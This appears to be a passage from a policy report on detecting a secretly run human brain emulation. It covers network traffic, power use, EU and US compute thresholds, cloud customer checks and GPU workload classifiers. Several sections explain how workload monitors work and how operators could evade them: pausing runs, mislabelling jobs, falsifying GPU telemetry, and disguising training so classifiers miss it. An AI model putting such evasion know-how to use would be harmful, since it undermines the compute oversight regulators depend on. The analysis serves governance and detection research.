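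Bundling helps only up to a point. Efficiency fell to 71% when Feng and colleagues ran half a brain on all 18,432 nodes, four times the minimum of 4,608 for a whole brain. Each node had less to calculate, so the calculation no longer covered the time that messages took. The earlier Fudan simulation eased the problem by grouping its GPUs and, as Wang and Aimone explain, giving each pair of groups a bridge to carry their traffic.

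Communication between nodes also limits smaller clusters. Golosio and colleagues call the exchange of spikes between nodes the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Their model of the vision-related areas of macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs, even though each GPU held only one of the 32 areas. The GPUs were an older type, so the figure is a poor guide to what an H100 cluster could do, but it shows that a simulation far smaller than a human brain can still run slower than real time.

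How much data an emulation would send between chips depends on where the program puts each neuron. Four bytes are enough to identify a neuron within its chip, so if every spike had to reach only one other chip, 86 billion neurons firing once a second would send about 17 megabytes a second from each of 20,000 GPUs. If a neuron's 2,000 or so synapses all sat on different chips, each GPU would send 34 gigabytes a second, about two thirds of what a 400-gigabit network link can carry. Brains have many short connections, so an operator who kept neighbouring neurons together would stay well below 34 gigabytes a second. Either way, the traffic would continue almost without pause, while training sends its data in bursts.

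The exchange need not happen 10,000 times a second, because a spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre. In CerebroSim the average delay was about 76 steps, and the program uses that time to send spikes early, when the network has spare capacity. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, loosen the timing further with software that synchronises the whole machine only once every several steps. When a spike arrives late, the software goes back and recalculates the affected neurons. With a model of a marmoset's brain on up to 174 nodes, it ran up to 1.4 times faster than the simulator it was based on. Someone recording network traffic from such a program might find no clear regular pattern.

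### How much electricity an emulation would use

A common measure of efficiency for brain simulators is energy per synaptic event, which Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) define in *Constructive community race* as the electricity a simulation uses divided by the number of times a spike reaches a synapse. The paper reviews efforts since 2018 to simulate the same patch of cortex faster. In 2018, a cluster of ordinary processors used about 9,900 nanojoules per event and ran 2.5 times slower than real time. By 2023, one consumer graphics card used 74 nanojoules and ran almost four times faster than real time. Schöfmann and colleagues' four chips used about 13 nanojoules.

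At that last rate, a human brain with every neuron firing once a second would use:

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 13 × 10^-9 joules = 2.2 million watts

A real brain uses about 20 watts. The estimate for an emulation rises in proportion to the firing rate, so at the test model's 3.2 spikes a second it would be about 7 megawatts.

The power can also be estimated from the hardware. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw up to 14 megawatts. The 2.2-megawatt estimate is lower partly because it leaves out most of the power used for communication. It is based on chips that sat side by side and kept all their data in their own memory, and Schöfmann and colleagues' model ran more slowly on eight chips than on four. The estimate also counts only the chips' own power. Senk and colleagues' definition uses power measured at the wall socket, including the network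 equipment, and some of the older results come closer to that.

The test chips were also busy the whole time. Each held about 75 million synapses, so a whole brain would need more than two million of them, and at real time each would have far less to do than in the test, which ran at 22.7 times real time. The 2.2-megawatt estimate assumes that the chips' power use would fall in proportion to their work. If it didn't fall at all, they would use about 160 megawatts. The true figure for those chips would lie between the two, depending on how much power they draw while waiting. Simulating detailed neurons would take more power. At an H100's best efficiency, the 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s needed to update five-compartment neurons would take about 3 megawatts.

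The 14-megawatt estimate could be too high, because a chip waiting for memory usually draws less than its maximum, and CerebroSim reached only about 1% of its machine's peak arithmetic speed. It could also be too low, because it leaves out servers and other equipment. Kimpson and colleagues assume 850 watts at peak plus 250 watts of overhead for each accelerator, which would bring 20,000 of them to 22 megawatts. The 56,000 H100s needed to keep every synapse would draw up to 39 megawatts for the chips alone.

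None of these totals would stand out among AI data centres. The 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster could draw 70 megawatts alone. A 2-megawatt emulation would be hard to notice there, and even a 14-megawatt one would account for only a fifth of the chips' power. Monitoring energy use, as Chomanski tentatively suggests, could therefore help an inspector list the buildings large enough to hold an emulation, but total energy use wouldn't show which of them had one.

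Changes in power draw over time might reveal more. Kimpson and colleagues expect a meter on a building or rack to take around ten readings a second. Each reading would average over about 1,000 cycles of a real-time emulation, so the load would look almost flat, like that of cryptocurrency mining, without the once-a-second swing of AI training. A probe clamped to a single GPU's power cable could pick up much faster changes. Gargiulo and Kulp used one that took 10 million readings a second and found that the telling signals from AI work lay mostly below 20,000 cycles a second, a range that would include an emulation's 10,000. Nobody has published such a recording of a large brain simulation, so whether the emulation's cycle would be visible is unknown.

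### What an operator could change

Scattered memory access would be the hardest feature to remove. Emulated neurons affect one another through spikes, and the program has to follow each spike to its synapses. Updating every synapse at every step would make access more regular but need at least ten times as many chips. The memory would also stay nearly full throughout the emulation.

An operator who wanted an emulated person's company or labour would probably keep the program running for months, because a person is supposed to go on existing. The long run would come more from this purpose than from the computation itself. But the operator could save the program's state, switch off the machines and restart it later, and the person need not notice the gap. Hardware faults would force some breaks anyway. A rule that required unbroken running would miss emulations with such breaks.

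Whether an emulation runs near real time depends on whom the emulated person interacts with. Senk and colleagues point out that simulators have good reason to run faster than real time unless they are in a closed loop with the real world, where each reacts to the other. A scientist studying learning would rather finish a simulated day in an hour. An emulation that talked with living people would have to keep roughly to their speed. It would finish quiet steps early and wait, and it would need spare capacity for moments when many neurons fired at once. An emulated person in a simulated world could run at any speed, provided the world ran at the same speed.

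An emulation would probably be connected to a body, real or simulated. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over how good the body must be. One side argues that a brain cut off from its senses and muscles stops working properly, and that skills and even temperament depend on the original body. The other replies that people keep their identities after losing limbs or organs, so an adequate substitute would do. Both positions are compatible with a physics program that simulates the body and exchanges data with the brain emulation many times a second. If that program ran in the same building, the emulation would send almost no data outside. The program would also need so little computing power compared with the brain that a monitor could easily overlook it.

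Other features depend on how the programmers write the code. The figure of 10,000 cycles a second assumes a time step of a tenth of a millisecond, and a different step or looser synchronisation would change it. A simulation on a GPU also has to start several small programs, called kernels, at every step. The simulator GeNN starts four, which would be 40,000 a second if the simulation ran in real time. Merging or rearranging the kernels would produce a different trace.

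Even idle matrix circuits are a weak sign of an emulation. CerebroSim used its processors' matrix instructions to generate the random numbers it needed to rebuild synapses. An emulation would have to store its wiring rather than regenerate it, but it could still use matrix instructions for other parts of the calculation, or the operator could run unrelated AI work on the spare circuits.

The choice of chip could affect an emulation's hardware behaviour more than any of these factors. Neuromorphic chips are processors designed to work like networks of neurons, and they do most of their work only when spikes arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Hala Point, a system of such chips at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Holding a human brain's synapses would take more than 1,300 systems of that size, so GPUs remain the likelier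 choice for now. An emulation on neuromorphic hardware would not behave like a GPU program, so measurements made on GPUs would be of little help in recognising it.

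## Do compute thresholds and customer checks reach a running emulation?

Several laws attach duties to very large amounts of computing. As they stood in December 2026, someone could run an emulated person on tens of thousands of GPUs for years without crossing any of their thresholds. Legislators wrote the thresholds to identify powerful AI models, so they cover only the computation used to train a model, not to run it.

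### The thresholds on the books

The European Union has the lowest threshold, in *Article 51* of its AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then takes on extra duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

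California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or "other material modifications" by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same wording in their definitions.

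New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and so does most of the Illinois act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That means the EU and California are the two with thresholds in force in late 2026. All three state laws put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

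The United States once had a federal threshold too. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The order also required anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained nothing on it.

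### Is an emulation a trained model?

Whether the surviving laws could cover an emulation depends on definitions written without brains in mind. In California, a frontier model must be an AI model, which the statute defines as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. An emulated person who hears a question and answers it probably fits. A frontier model must also be a "foundation model", meaning that its developer trained it on a broad data set and designed it for general output, and that it can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. An emulated adult could learn many jobs, but scans and recordings of one brain are hardly a broad data set, and the engineers would be trying to reproduce one person. Each of these points is open to dispute, and no court has had reason to settle them.

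The EU's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, is looser. It covers models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, among other kinds of output, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. An emulation that talked would meet the language condition. But the Act's duties fall mainly on companies that place models on the market, which someone secretly holding an emulated person would have no reason to do.

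If a regulator accepted that an emulation was a general-purpose or foundation model, the computation used to fit it to brain data could plausibly count as training. A scan shows where the synapses are, but engineers would probably have to infer some of their strengths and some neuron properties by running the model, comparing its activity with recordings and adjusting its parameters until the two agreed, much as in AI training.

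Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates leave out the computation needed for fitting. In AI training, working out how to adjust a model usually takes about twice as much computation as running it, so each second of fitted activity would take roughly three times as much computation as a second of plain simulation. At that ratio, their clock-driven model, which needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, would use 10^26 FLOP after about 28 days of simulated activity, or about a thousand passes through a 40-minute recording. A single pass would use about 10^23 FLOP, the figure in the Commission's guidelines.

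A laboratory that fitted an emulation might therefore cross a compute threshold. Someone who ran a stolen copy would not, because the state laws define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to. The theft might also go unreported. Under SB 53, developers must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, and harm to an emulated person probably would not count as either. The statute also defines a weight as a parameter adjusted through training, which may not cover any synapse strengths taken directly from the scan. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

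A regulator could also argue that an emulation's training never ends, because forming memories changes its synapse strengths for as long as it runs, and that every operation therefore counts toward the threshold. The wording of the state laws is against this reading, because they count modifications that "the developer applies", and an emulation forms memories without the developer applying anything. The reading would also cover any AI model that updates itself while in use, which could provoke opposition from companies with no interest in brain emulation.

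California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. But the review is meant to keep the definitions matched to the frontier of AI development, so it is unlikely to produce a rule on running emulations. That would probably take a new statute.

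### If running time counted

A legislature could rewrite the thresholds to count the computation used in running a program. The time an emulation took to reach one would then be the threshold divided by its computing rate:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 7.1 × 10^6 seconds, or about 83 days

The answer depends heavily on which estimate of the rate is right. The times below are calculated, assuming the emulation runs continuously in real time.

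| Estimate of the rate | FLOP/s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrophysiological model with 10,000 compartments per neuron (2008) | 10^22 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Clock-driven model with five compartments per neuron (2025) | 1.4 × 10^19 | 8 days | 83 days |
| Event-driven model with learning, central case (2026 memo) | 6 × 10^17 | 6 months | 5.3 years |
| Any program that matches the brain's abilities (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 320 years | 3,200 years |

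The event-driven row matters most, because a real-time emulation would almost certainly have to skip silent synapses. The emulated person could be captive for more than five years before a regulator had grounds to act under a 10^26 threshold. Better software would lengthen the delay, since a more efficient emulation takes longer to reach the same total. Running the emulation at half speed would double the delay.

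The 5.3-year figure also depends on how one counts operations. The memo's rate counts two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation. The state laws don't distinguish between number sizes, so a literal count would roughly double the rate and cut the time to about 2.6 years. The laws also count the integer operations used to deliver spikes, which FLOP estimates leave out.

A regulator would have to estimate the total compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, presents two methods for doing this for training runs. The parameter-based method uses the size and design of the model, and the hardware-based method uses the machines. The two should give similar answers for ordinary AI training, because it keeps the chips fairly busy, but they could differ by a factor of more than thirty for an emulation.

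The gap arises because an emulation needs many chips mainly for their memory. Twenty thousand H100s can do about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s at peak, but that figure includes matrix circuits that an emulation would mostly leave idle. A regulator who multiplied peak speed by running time would count 10^26 FLOP after 58 days, while one who counted only the emulation's own arithmetic would reach that total after 5.3 years. Careful hardware-based estimates adjust for the share of peak speed that a program achieves, which here would remove nearly all of the peak-based total.

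A law on emulations might therefore work better if it counted chip-hours, which measure how much hardware a job occupied and for how long, regardless of how much arithmetic it did. The law would still have to specify whether the count restarts when an operator saves and reloads an emulation, and whether two copies of the same person share one total.

### What cloud providers are asked to check

A compute threshold has no effect unless someone notices that a job has crossed it. If the operator rents machines, the rental company could notice. Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $350 million a year, and few customers spend that much without a negotiated contract and a salesperson who knows them.

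Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers take on four roles in regulating AI. As securers, they would protect customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they would retain high-level information on who used their machines and how much. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their claims about their workloads. As enforcers, they would cut off customers who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues compare this with the duties of banks, which must identify their customers and keep records that help investigators trace illicit money.

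Under these proposals, a provider would in many cases keep its records and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, though regulators might require advance reports of large training runs. Records kept this way would be more useful for investigating an illegal emulation than for discovering one. If a former employee reported that a company was holding an emulated person, the provider could show which account had rented the machines and since when.

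Heim and colleagues also note that providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material. This precedent is close to the comparison Bostrom and Shulman drew between protecting digital minds and protecting children. One common way to find such material is to compare stored files with digital fingerprints of known images. A register of stolen brain scans could allow a similar check, but the check would fail if nobody knew the scan had been stolen or if the customer encrypted it before uploading.

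In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable AI models. Two months later, Heim and colleagues recommended extending the record keeping to domestic customers who used frontier-scale computing. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump rescinded Order 14110, the basis for the part about AI training. The identity checks rested on an earlier order, from January 2021, but no final rule on them appears to have followed. Under a finished rule, providers would have known who their foreign customers were, but they would not have had to report a customer running an emulation unless that customer was also training a model.

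Customer checks have since entered American law through export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets companies export certain advanced chips to China if, among other conditions, the recipient carries out "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A second rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers remote access to chips in other countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued it, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American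 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

The November rule depends on how much computing a customer receives, whereas the AI laws depend on what a developer trained. A Chinese company that rented a large cluster abroad to run an emulation would apparently trigger the licence requirement, just as it would by running a chatbot. A German or American company that did the same would not. To comply, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customer and track how much computing it supplies, but it can do both without knowing anything about the program.

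### What a provider would still not know

A provider would know from its ordinary records who paid for an emulation's machines, how many chips the customer held and for how long, and could see how much data went in and out. With basic monitoring, it could see that the memory was nearly full and that the job ran for months at a steady load. This would be enough to put the customer on a short list of very large users.

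Compute thresholds and customer checks would not show whether a job was an emulation, whose brain it came from, or whether that person had agreed. A customer could call the job a model of disease spreading through a population, and billing records would not contradict the claim. Verifying the customer's identity would not reveal their intentions either. Someone who had stolen a scan could set up a company with a real address, a clean payment history and a plausible line of business, as money launderers do.

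Looking inside the job would answer more of these questions but would greatly reduce privacy. Heim and colleagues think that oversight of frontier AI raises fewer privacy problems than it might seem, because it concerns a small number of companies and data protection law mainly protects individuals. With an emulation, the customer might be a company, but the data would include a person's memories. An inspector who searched them carelessly would intrude on the person the law was meant to protect.

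### A threshold on running capacity

The main alternative is to require anyone who controls enough hardware to run an emulation to report that hardware, whatever they use it for. This would suit emulations better than a training threshold, because an emulation needs a large machine from the moment it starts until it stops. A regulator would not have to wait for total compute to build up or decide whether an emulation's learning counts as training. The rule would also cover people who own their machines and so have no cloud provider to check them.

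Order 14110's threshold of 10^20 operations a second was the nearest precedent, but it was too high for this purpose. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 20,000 of them reach only a fifth of the threshold, and the 56,000 that an unpruned emulation would need reach a little over half. However, the order did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Counted that way, 56,000 H100s would just cross the threshold.

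The California Legislature tried to put a similar threshold into state law. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) used the same figure of 10^20 operations a second to define a computing cluster. It would have required cluster operators to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. A rule on emulations would need roughly this combination of a capacity threshold and a customer check, but the bill's check was still based on the computing needed for training.

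The threshold would have to fall to about 10^19 operations a second to catch an emulation on 10,000 H100s, the low end of the 2026 memo's range. A memory threshold would probably work better, because it would avoid the argument over number formats and because memory determines the size of the machine. For 10,000 H100s, it would be about 0.8 petabytes of fast memory. The law would have to define fast memory carefully, because CerebroSim ran at human scale on a supercomputer that relies mostly on slower memory.

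*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other criteria lawyers have considered for deciding which AI models to regulate: benchmark scores, revenue, number of users, type of use and number of parameters. A secret emulation would have no published scores and perhaps no revenue or users. Its parameter count would be distinctive, since 170 trillion synapse strengths is probably far more than any current AI model contains, but only the operator could count them directly. An outsider would have to infer the number from memory use.

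The objection to a capacity threshold is that it would cover many ordinary data centres. If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents, they could make up as many as 400 clusters of 100,000 chips, or 4,000 clusters of 10,000. The true numbers would be lower, because many chips are in smaller groups, but nearly all the reported clusters would be running AI and, for now, none would be running an emulation. Heim and colleagues defend their own scheme partly on the grounds that it affects only the few companies able to build or run frontier AI, and a lower threshold would weaken that defence.

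How much this matters depends on what the duty involves. Reporting a building's location and capacity once is cheap, and governments may want that list for AI policy anyway. Inspecting thousands of sites would be much more expensive and would expose many companies' secrets. A narrower rule could apply only when a single customer holds more than a set amount of GPU memory for, say, thirty consecutive days. That would exclude cloud buildings shared by thousands of small customers, along with most weather models and other short scientific jobs. It would still cover AI companies' inference machines, which would still be hard to tell apart from an emulation.

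Any such threshold would have to change over time. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better emulation algorithms would lower the threshold towards the capacity of machines that ordinary businesses own. If an emulation ever needed only the 15 or so H100s that Carlsmith's estimate implies, the world's current stock of chips could supply more than two million machines of that size, too many for a capacity threshold to narrow the search.

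## How well can monitors tell one workload from another?

The best published classifiers separate AI training from other work with 97 to 98% accuracy, using only a GPU's power draw or the readings it reports about itself. Researchers built them to identify AI workloads, and none of the jobs named in their datasets is a neural simulation. Nobody knows how well such a classifier would recognise a brain emulation, although the published results suggest where it would be less accurate.

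### How a workload classifier works

A workload classifier predicts what kind of job is running from a record of readings, such as a GPU's power draw over half a minute. To build one, designers record many known jobs, cut each record into windows of equal length, and reduce each window to a list of numbers called features. A feature might be the average power, how much the power varies, or the strength of any regular rhythm. The designers label each window with the kind of job that produced it, then fit a program to predict the label from the features.

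Most of the studies described here use a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power swings by more than a tenth. The fitting program builds each tree from a different random sample of windows and features, so the trees make different mistakes, and the forest outputs the most common label among the trees. The share of trees that agree is a rough measure of confidence, and a regulator can choose how high it must be before anyone investigates.

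A reported accuracy means little unless the reader knows which data was held out for testing. If windows from one run appear in both the training and test data, the forest may only be recognising that run. Careful studies hold out whole runs, whole AI models or whole types of GPU. A forest that still works on a type of GPU missing from its training data has probably learned something about the computation rather than the quirks of one chip.

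None of these tests covers a new kind of job. A random forest can only assign the labels it was built with, so if those are training, inference and non-AI work, it will classify an emulation as one of the three, perhaps with high confidence.

### Recognising supercomputer jobs from their power draw

Supercomputer operators had an early reason to want such tools, because users sometimes misuse the machines. In a 2014 case, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine belonging to the US National Science Foundation.

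In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tested whether they could tell what a rack of 36 computers was running from a single sensor. They recorded the rack's electric current 120 times a second while it ran benchmark programs that imitate fluid dynamics, plasma physics and other scientific work, with 50 runs of each. Their random forest classifier identified six of ten programs well, three of them perfectly. Even when they mixed in recordings of other jobs, it could identify particular programs with a precision of up to 97% (the share of its identifications that were right) and a recall of 95% (the share of the program's samples that it found).

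The failures are more relevant to emulation. The forest correctly identified only 3% of the samples from a conjugate-gradient program, which reads memory in an irregular order, as a spiking simulation does. It often confused this program with one whose current was almost constant. Copos and Peisert concluded that steady programs gave their method little information, and that it could identify only programs included in its examples. An emulation would probably be missing from the examples, and its current would probably look steady too, because at 120 readings a second, each reading would average over about 83 cycles of a real-time emulation.

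In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment on one IBM server with meters at the wall socket. They used a simpler classifier, which gives each window the label of the most similar known windows. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 98% across benchmark programs written for processors that share memory and 85% across versions that pass messages between separate processes.

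An emulation repeats a sequence of fairly ordinary steps, so recognising each step separately might help. In *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, Granados, Probst and colleagues split power records into phases and matched each phase to a known program, using 388 records from 21 benchmarks, in order to recognise new combinations of known work. In a real-time emulation, however, a cycle lasts a tenth of a millisecond, so a meter would need to take tens of thousands of readings a second to separate the phases.

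In *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues built a classifier from 2021 power records for Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The records had no useful labels, so the researchers grouped jobs by the shape of their power draw. Of about 200,000 jobs, roughly 60,000 fell into 119 clean groups. The classifier measures how far a new job is from the centre of each group and labels the job "unknown" if even the nearest centre is too far away.

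Karimi and colleagues fitted their classifier, which could label a job "unknown", to the earlier months of the year and tested it on later ones. It picked out unfamiliar jobs 82 to 91% of the time. A conventional classifier that had to choose a known group did much worse as new work arrived, with 49% accuracy over the following three months in one test. Karimi's system might label an emulation "unknown", but it would do the same to every other new program, and most of the year's jobs had fitted no clean group. Someone would still have to find out what each unknown job was.

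Other researchers built datasets specifically for AI. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) published readings from a shared cluster, with labels for 3,430 jobs, each running one of ten neural network designs. A classifier built only on those labels could tell AI models apart but would have no category for anything else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification from cloud providers' ordinary records as unsolved. Two studies from 2026 made the most progress since then.

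### Built-in readings, once a second

Recent Nvidia GPUs can report nine readings without slowing down: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the host computer. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre hardware. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were AI training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. The researchers had disguised the work in 421 of the training runs.

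They calculated 166 features for each window. Most are basic statistics, 13 for each of the nine readings. Others measure rhythms, how memory fills up at the start of a job, and how much power the chip draws relative to how busy it is.

With 30-second windows, a forest of 400 decision trees distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and found 98.9% of the training windows. Always answering "training" would have been right for about 62% of the runs. Five-second windows worked almost as well. Logistic regression, which only adds up the separate evidence from each feature, reached 89.8% accuracy, so some of the information must lie in combinations of features.

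The forest was also accurate on unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and above 99% for the other. Variety in the examples mattered, because a forest fitted to a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

The experiments also held out one ordinary workload at a time, and the average accuracy on the held-out workload was 97.6%. This is the closest published test of how a classifier handles a workload that was not in its training examples, but most of the held-out workloads had close relatives among those examples. Examples of one language model in training are good evidence about the next one, but an emulation would have no such relative. The experiments also used at most eight GPUs, while an emulation would need tens of thousands.

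### A probe on the power cable

An operator who controls the software around a GPU could falsify its built-in readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside, with their probe on the power cable of one H200. They made ten five-second recordings of each job, 930 in all. The jobs were 25 non-AI workloads, plus inference and three forms of training on each of 17 language models.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses two random forests, one to separate AI work from everything else and one to sort the AI work into training and inference. Its 30 features mostly describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and none depends on the size of the current. On language models that were not in the examples it learned from, it labelled 97% of recordings correctly, compared with 55% for always choosing "training". Its F1 score, averaged over training, inference and non-AI work, was 0.955.

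The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy on AI work was still almost 95% when the data was thinned to about 38,000 readings a second. Data from an emulation could be thinned less, because a monitor needs more than 20,000 readings a second to detect a rhythm of 10,000 cycles a second, and several times as many to distinguish the steps within each cycle.

The inference recordings covered a model reading its prompt but not writing its answer, which depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. This omission is significant because writing answers is probably the AI job that loads a chip most like a spiking simulation does. The result also comes from a single chip, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on other hardware.

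In both studies, detection fell when operators disguised their training, especially in ways that the classifier had not met before.

### Timing puzzles

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, assumes that an inspector can trust neither the GPU nor the computer around it. The inspector sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which will be late if the chip is busy with something else. Monfared and colleagues tried four kinds of puzzle:

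- a search for an input that gives a rare result, which many circuits can work on at once
- a chain of calculations that the chip has to do in order
- a large matrix multiplication
- a calculation on random data that has to stay in the GPU's fast memory, since reading it from anywhere else takes noticeably longer

One experiment ran a search puzzle on an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre chip, alongside two language models. Both models slowed the answers, and the one that used about 9 gigabytes of memory slowed them more than the one that used 2. The delay shows how full a chip is, not what is running on it, so a chip filled by an emulation could look like one filled by a chatbot.

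Combining the puzzles might reveal more. An emulation would fill the memory but leave the matrix circuits mostly free, so the chip might solve a matrix puzzle fairly promptly yet have no space for the random data. This is an inference, and the contrast might be weak because solving matrix puzzles also requires reading memory quickly.

### Why training is easy to recognise

Training a model on a page of text uses roughly three times the energy of having the model read the page, because training adds a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari consider this a physical limit that operators can't avoid, and think energy may matter more as operators find ways to hide other signs.

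It is less clear how much the present results depend on energy. Like Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, Rahman and Tajdari's recommended version has two forests. The one that detects training uses the shapes and rhythms of the power signal but not absolute power levels, which would tie it to particular chips. Both designs therefore work mainly because power changes in a characteristic way during training.

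The clearest change is the dip in power at each optimizer update, when the signal also shifts towards low frequencies. Even a single update can be visible in a five-second recording.

An emulation has no backward pass and doesn't need to stop at intervals to update everything at once, so a monitor that looked for an optimizer update would not find one. Even if the emulation could learn, it would change its synapse strengths as spikes arrived, mixing the changes into the rest of the computation.

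*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, suggests repeated changes to a model's weights in memory as another sign of training. They thought a way to monitor this could be ready in under three years. Such a monitor might react to an emulation that learns, because its synapse strengths would keep changing, but probably not to one with fixed strengths. They also note that AI work may use low-precision numbers more often than other work does. An emulation that stored its synapses in 16 bits to save memory would look more like AI by that measure.

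Monitors that look for a slow rhythm in power use can also mistake other loads for training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, five loads that involved no training all scored as training because their power rose and fell on a similar schedule. One was a power controller that kept overshooting and correcting itself. A real-time emulation has no such slow rhythm, so such a detector would probably classify it as something other than training and report nothing.

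### What the non-AI examples include

The datasets contain more varieties of AI than of anything else, and the non-AI jobs are mostly short benchmarks.

| Study | What it recorded | Non-AI jobs | Any neural simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Current to a rack of 36 computers | Benchmarks imitating fluid dynamics, plasma physics and other science | No |
| Köhler and colleagues | Wall-socket power of one server | Benchmarks from the same fluid-dynamics suite | No |
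| *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* | Processor and GPU readings from a shared cluster | None with labels | No |
| Karimi and colleagues | Power draw of jobs on Summit | Real jobs, grouped by power pattern rather than by program | Unknown |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings on nine GPU models | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and video, idle chips, 14 miscellaneous runs | None named |
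| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 25 jobs, nearly all single operations repeated in a loop | No |

Rahman and Tajdari's examples of scientific computing are Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, and n-body simulations. They made 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of mining, 36 of rendering and video, and 34 with the chips idle. They acknowledge that real data centres run a wider range of jobs.

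Gargiulo and Kulp list every non-AI job. The list includes an idle chip, four kinds of matrix multiplication, two Fourier transforms, a convolution, a sort, a sum, a running total, a transposition, element-by-element arithmetic, random-number generation, a histogram and a search for the largest values. It also includes softmax and layer normalisation, which are operations taken from AI models. The rest concern memory: a copy within the chip, a transfer from the host, random reads, random writes, multiplication by a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros), a test that overloads the cache, and a test in which many threads try to update the same locations.

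Several of these operations resemble parts of a spiking simulation. Delivering spikes involves random reads, scattered additions and sometimes several threads updating the same neuron, and a table of synapses is a kind of sparse matrix. But Gargiulo and Kulp ran each operation alone, while a simulation cycles through several of them thousands of times a second, so their results do not show that a classifier would recognise the combination.

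### How today's classifiers might label an emulation

The designs allow some guesses about how the forests would label an emulation. Rahman and Tajdari's first forest relies heavily on a job's memory use, its power draw and how busy it keeps the chip. An emulation would fill nearly all the memory and might keep the chip busy for long periods, as large AI jobs typically do, whereas mining and many n-body simulations need little memory. The first forest could therefore label an emulation as AI. The second would then label it as inference because it lacks the rhythm of training, and a regulator who cared only about training would ignore it.

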